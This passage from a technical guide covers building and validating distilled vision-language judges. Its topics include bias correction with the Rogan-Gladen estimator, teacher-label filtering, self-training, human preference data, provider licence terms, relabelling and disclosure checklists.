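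Reusing old labels causes a less obvious error. In the example, the student passes 116 of the 120 good outputs (96.7%) and fails 60 of the 80 bad ones (75%). If it keeps these rates on a new model whose true pass rate is 30%, it will pass 46.5% of that model's outputs, and subtracting the old 8-point correction gives 38.5%. The old correction is too small because a weaker model produces more bad outputs for the student to pass by mistake.

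Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen estimator for this situation:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where q₁ is the share of good outputs that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad outputs that it fails. For the new model, it gives the correct 30%. For the original 10,000 outputs, it gives 62.8%, with a wider interval of plus or minus 5.8 points.

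This estimator needs a fairly accurate judge. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that if q₀ and q₁ are equal, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time. Otherwise, the same number of human labels would give a better estimate without the judge. They tested seven text judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between models' answers, and none was accurate enough to make the method worthwhile. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

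The Rogan-Gladen estimator also fails if the student's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose models A and B have true pass rates of 62% and 58%. The student passes 95% of good answers from both models, but it passes 25% of A's bad answers and 45% of B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Student's pass rate | 68.4 | 74.0 |
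| Corrected with A's error rates | 62.0 | 70.0 |

The correction widens B's false lead from 5.6 to 8 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data when text judges marked biology answers. He measures judge quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction multiplies an error in the shared rates by 1/J, so reusing rates is most dangerous with weak judges.

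Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction across models. But once the developer has human labels for every model, prediction-powered inference with a separate correction for each is simpler and usually more precise. For a small student that will judge new model families, 100 new labels per model seem more useful than 1,000 labels on an old model's answers.

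### Keeping only the teacher's verified judgments

A correction adjusts an average afterward, but better training labels can also improve the individual verdicts. One way to improve the labels is to check the teacher against known outcomes, as *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does. Its judge processes an AI agent's run on a computer and classifies whether the agent completed its task, so that successful runs can be used to train the agent.

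GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged recorded runs and described each screenshot. The researchers kept only the 4,700 judgments that matched verified outcomes and added examples that describe changes between screenshots. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B on both sets, training a small adapter using 32 A100 chips. This student is far larger than most judges discussed here, but the same filter would work for a model of any size.

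The table gives precision and recall in percent. The voting methods accept a run only if every vote is "success".

| Judge | AgentRewardBench precision | AgentRewardBench recall | ScienceBoard precision | ScienceBoard recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (base model) | 64.5 | 83.4 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 73.5 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 80.1 |
| Four votes | 76.1 | 79.5 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
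| Four votes with two models | 81.2 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 74.2 |

Fine-tuning raised precision by 9 points on AgentRewardBench but by only 2 on ScienceBoard, a test with scientific software, where voting helped much more. In Sun and colleagues' results, recall fell on one benchmark and didn't change on the other, although they write that fine-tuning mainly improves recall. They didn't train a judge on the unfiltered labels, so the effect of filtering is unknown.

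When the outcome is already known, the teacher adds only the explanation. Filtering out the cases where the teacher's verdict was wrong doesn't ensure that the remaining explanations are sound, because a teacher can guess right. The removed cases are also probably the hard ones, so the student trains on easier cases than it will have to judge in use. Developers could instead keep the hard cases and use the known outcome as the reward in reinforcement learning, without the teacher's explanations.

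### Training without a teacher

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta in which the judge produces its own labels. The researchers started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and about 100,000 image questions. For captions and other long answers, the model wrote an answer and then an altered version with wrong details, such as colonial buildings in place of skyscrapers. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as better than a randomly chosen different one.

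The model then judged these pairs in both orders. The researchers kept its reasoning only when it chose the expected answer both times, fine-tuned the judge on that reasoning, and repeated the process. The share of usable data rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38% to 51% according to the abstract, or to 53.8% in the full results for the fourth round. The base model started well below chance, so it must have had a problem beyond weak judgment, such as position bias or unusable replies. Fixing that problem may explain much of the gain. GPT-4o scored 62.4%, and the student beat it only on general instructions, by about one point.

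The gain was much smaller on Multimodal RewardBench, from 49.9% to 53.9%. Accuracy on safety barely changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, because the researchers created no harmful answers for training. Accuracy in judging whether captions were correct fell from 58% to 52% on NoCaps, which has more varied images. Lin and colleagues used the two benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so the final figures may be slightly too high.

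Surprisingly, pairs based on the most common answer worked better than pairs based on the known correct answer, partly because this method produced more training data. Some advantage remained when the researchers made the datasets equal in size, and they can only guess why.

The method needs no annotators and no fees for a commercial teacher, but the model must generate many answers and judgments in every round. The method works best for errors that a program can create. Pi and colleagues' smaller judge, which also learned from planted errors, did much better on VL-RewardBench. A better base model or reinforcement learning may therefore matter more than extra rounds of self-training.

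### Paying for human preferences

EditReward's human preferences cover 9,557 editing instructions, each with seven edited images. Annotators scored each image from 1 to 4 on how well it followed the instruction and on visual quality. Seven images make 21 pairs, so scoring about 67,000 images produced roughly 200,000 preference pairs. Scoring images individually is a useful way to reduce labelling, although pairs that share an image are not independent.

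Sometimes one edit in a pair follows the instruction better but the other looks better. When such a pair tied overall, Wu and colleagues included it in the training data twice, with opposite labels. They trained the judge for two passes over the data on eight A800 GPUs.

EditReward beats GPT-5 on some tests of image editing but isn't a better judge in general. The better of its two 7-billion-parameter versions scored 65.7% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5, but on ImagenHub its correlation with human scores was 0.352, below GPT-5's 0.409. On the researchers' own benchmark, the two were nearly tied, with EditReward at 38.4% and GPT-5 at 37.8%.

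Wu and colleagues also tested two harder categories, changes to text within an image and changes of style, using images from a new source. EditReward was right on 46.8% of 438 pairs and GPT-4o on 41.7%. On the text edits alone, EditReward led by only about six pairs.

The best comparison with model-made labels is ADIEE, an earlier judge that trained on about 100,000 of them and scored 60.0% on GenAI-Bench. EditReward scored nearly 6 points higher, possibly because it used human labels, but it also had more data and a different base model. Human labels seem most worthwhile for qualities that depend on taste, although people disagree about these more. The annotators agreed less on visual quality (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, where 1 is perfect) than on following instructions (0.67).

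### Mixed formats, several teachers and uncertain cases

The strongest evidence is for training on both answer formats. It comes from Zangooei and colleagues' text judges, for which this training worked better than merging separately trained judges.

The evidence for using several teachers is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' text experiment, adding Qwen's labels offset much of GPT-4's bias, but adding GPT-3.5's hardly helped. A second teacher helps if it makes different mistakes, which developers can check easily by counting the human-labelled items that both teachers get wrong. If each teacher is wrong on 20% of items, the second adds little when both are wrong on 18%, but when both are wrong on only 5%, comparing their verdicts will expose most of the errors.

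A developer can also send the student's uncertain cases to the teacher. Suppose the student is right on 78% of all items but on only 55% of the fifth where its repeated runs disagree most. If the teacher is right on 75% of that fifth, using the teacher's judgments there raises overall accuracy to 82%. If the teacher is right on 85% of all items, sending it a random fifth instead would raise overall accuracy to only 79.4%.

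No one has tested this method directly on the distilled judges discussed here. *CODA* supports it indirectly. Requiring all votes to agree removed many false successes, so disagreement between runs does flag errors, but it won't flag cases where the student confidently follows a misleading cue in the text.

Uncertain cases are good candidates for new training labels too, but they can't replace the random sample in the correction. If the developer sends some cases to the teacher, the 200 labelled outputs have to go through the same process so the correction applies to the whole system.

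### Permission to train on the teacher's outputs

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers from using OpenAI's output to develop competing AI models unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) had an exception for models whose main purpose is to categorise, classify or organise data. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models. Anthropic's *K12 terms* have the same clause and allow exceptions that Anthropic expressly approves. Google's terms for the Gemini API also forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it.

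These clauses don't settle whether a judge is a competing model. A private judge that outputs only a score resembles a classifier and has a narrow purpose, while one that also writes explanations is closer to a general vision-language model. Both replace calls that the developer would otherwise pay the provider for. Selling or publishing the judge would strengthen the case that it competes. Researchers have released judges trained on GPT-4o's labels, but that doesn't establish that the terms allow it.

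Developers should check how the current agreement defines its exceptions, including whether they cover releasing the model, and get written approval if the answer is unclear. They should also keep a copy of the terms that applied when they collected the labels. They would not need to rely on these exceptions if they instead used an open teacher with a suitable licence, human labels or planted errors.

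### When to relabel

The developer should collect new human labels before anyone relies on the student's verdicts for a new answer format, criterion, subject or family of answering models. Even when none of these is new, the developer should label a fresh random sample at regular intervals and check whether the correction has changed.

In the example, the student was 8 points too lenient. Suppose a sample of 200 from the next quarter has 37 false passes and 3 false failures, which makes the student 17 points too lenient. The increase is 9 points, plus or minus about 7 (95% interval), so the student has probably become more lenient. The new sample can correct the new average immediately, but the share of wrong verdicts has also risen from 12% to 20%, so the student needs retraining if individual verdicts matter.

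Before relabelling the training data, the developer should test whether the old teacher can still judge the newer answers. Singh and colleagues' text experiments suggest that retraining from the base model works better than updating the old student. Scoring the same outputs with the old and new judges for one round then shows how much of any change in scores comes from the new judge.

### What to disclose

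*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. The questions fill five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the judge's development, its final set-up and its evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues designed the questions around text summarisation, safety training and data labelling, so the cards need some additions for a distilled vision-language judge.

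| Topic in *LLJ Cards* | Addition for a distilled vision-language judge |
|---|---|
| Model version, size and date of access | The same details for the teacher and base model |
| Whether the model is proprietary | The terms that applied to the teacher's labels, and any approval |
| Final prompt | The teacher's prompt, and the formats and criteria in the training data |
| Test data and hard cases | Image sources, overlap with training, and the models that wrote the answers |
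| Tests of validity, with results not only as averages | Teacher, base model and student on the same human-labelled items, with unreadable replies counted separately |
| How the final score was computed | Raw and corrected rates, and any cases sent to the teacher |
| Limitations | Formats, criteria, subjects and languages that nobody tested |
| Plans to maintain or retire the judge | The date of the next human sample, and the change that would trigger retraining |

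Arawjo's checklist adds how the developer chose the items for human labelling, who the raters were, how well they agreed with each other, and the effective sample size. For the student in the example, the main result could read: "The judge passed 70% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200, it passed 68% and people passed 60%. The corrected pass rate is 62% (95% interval: 57% to 67%)."
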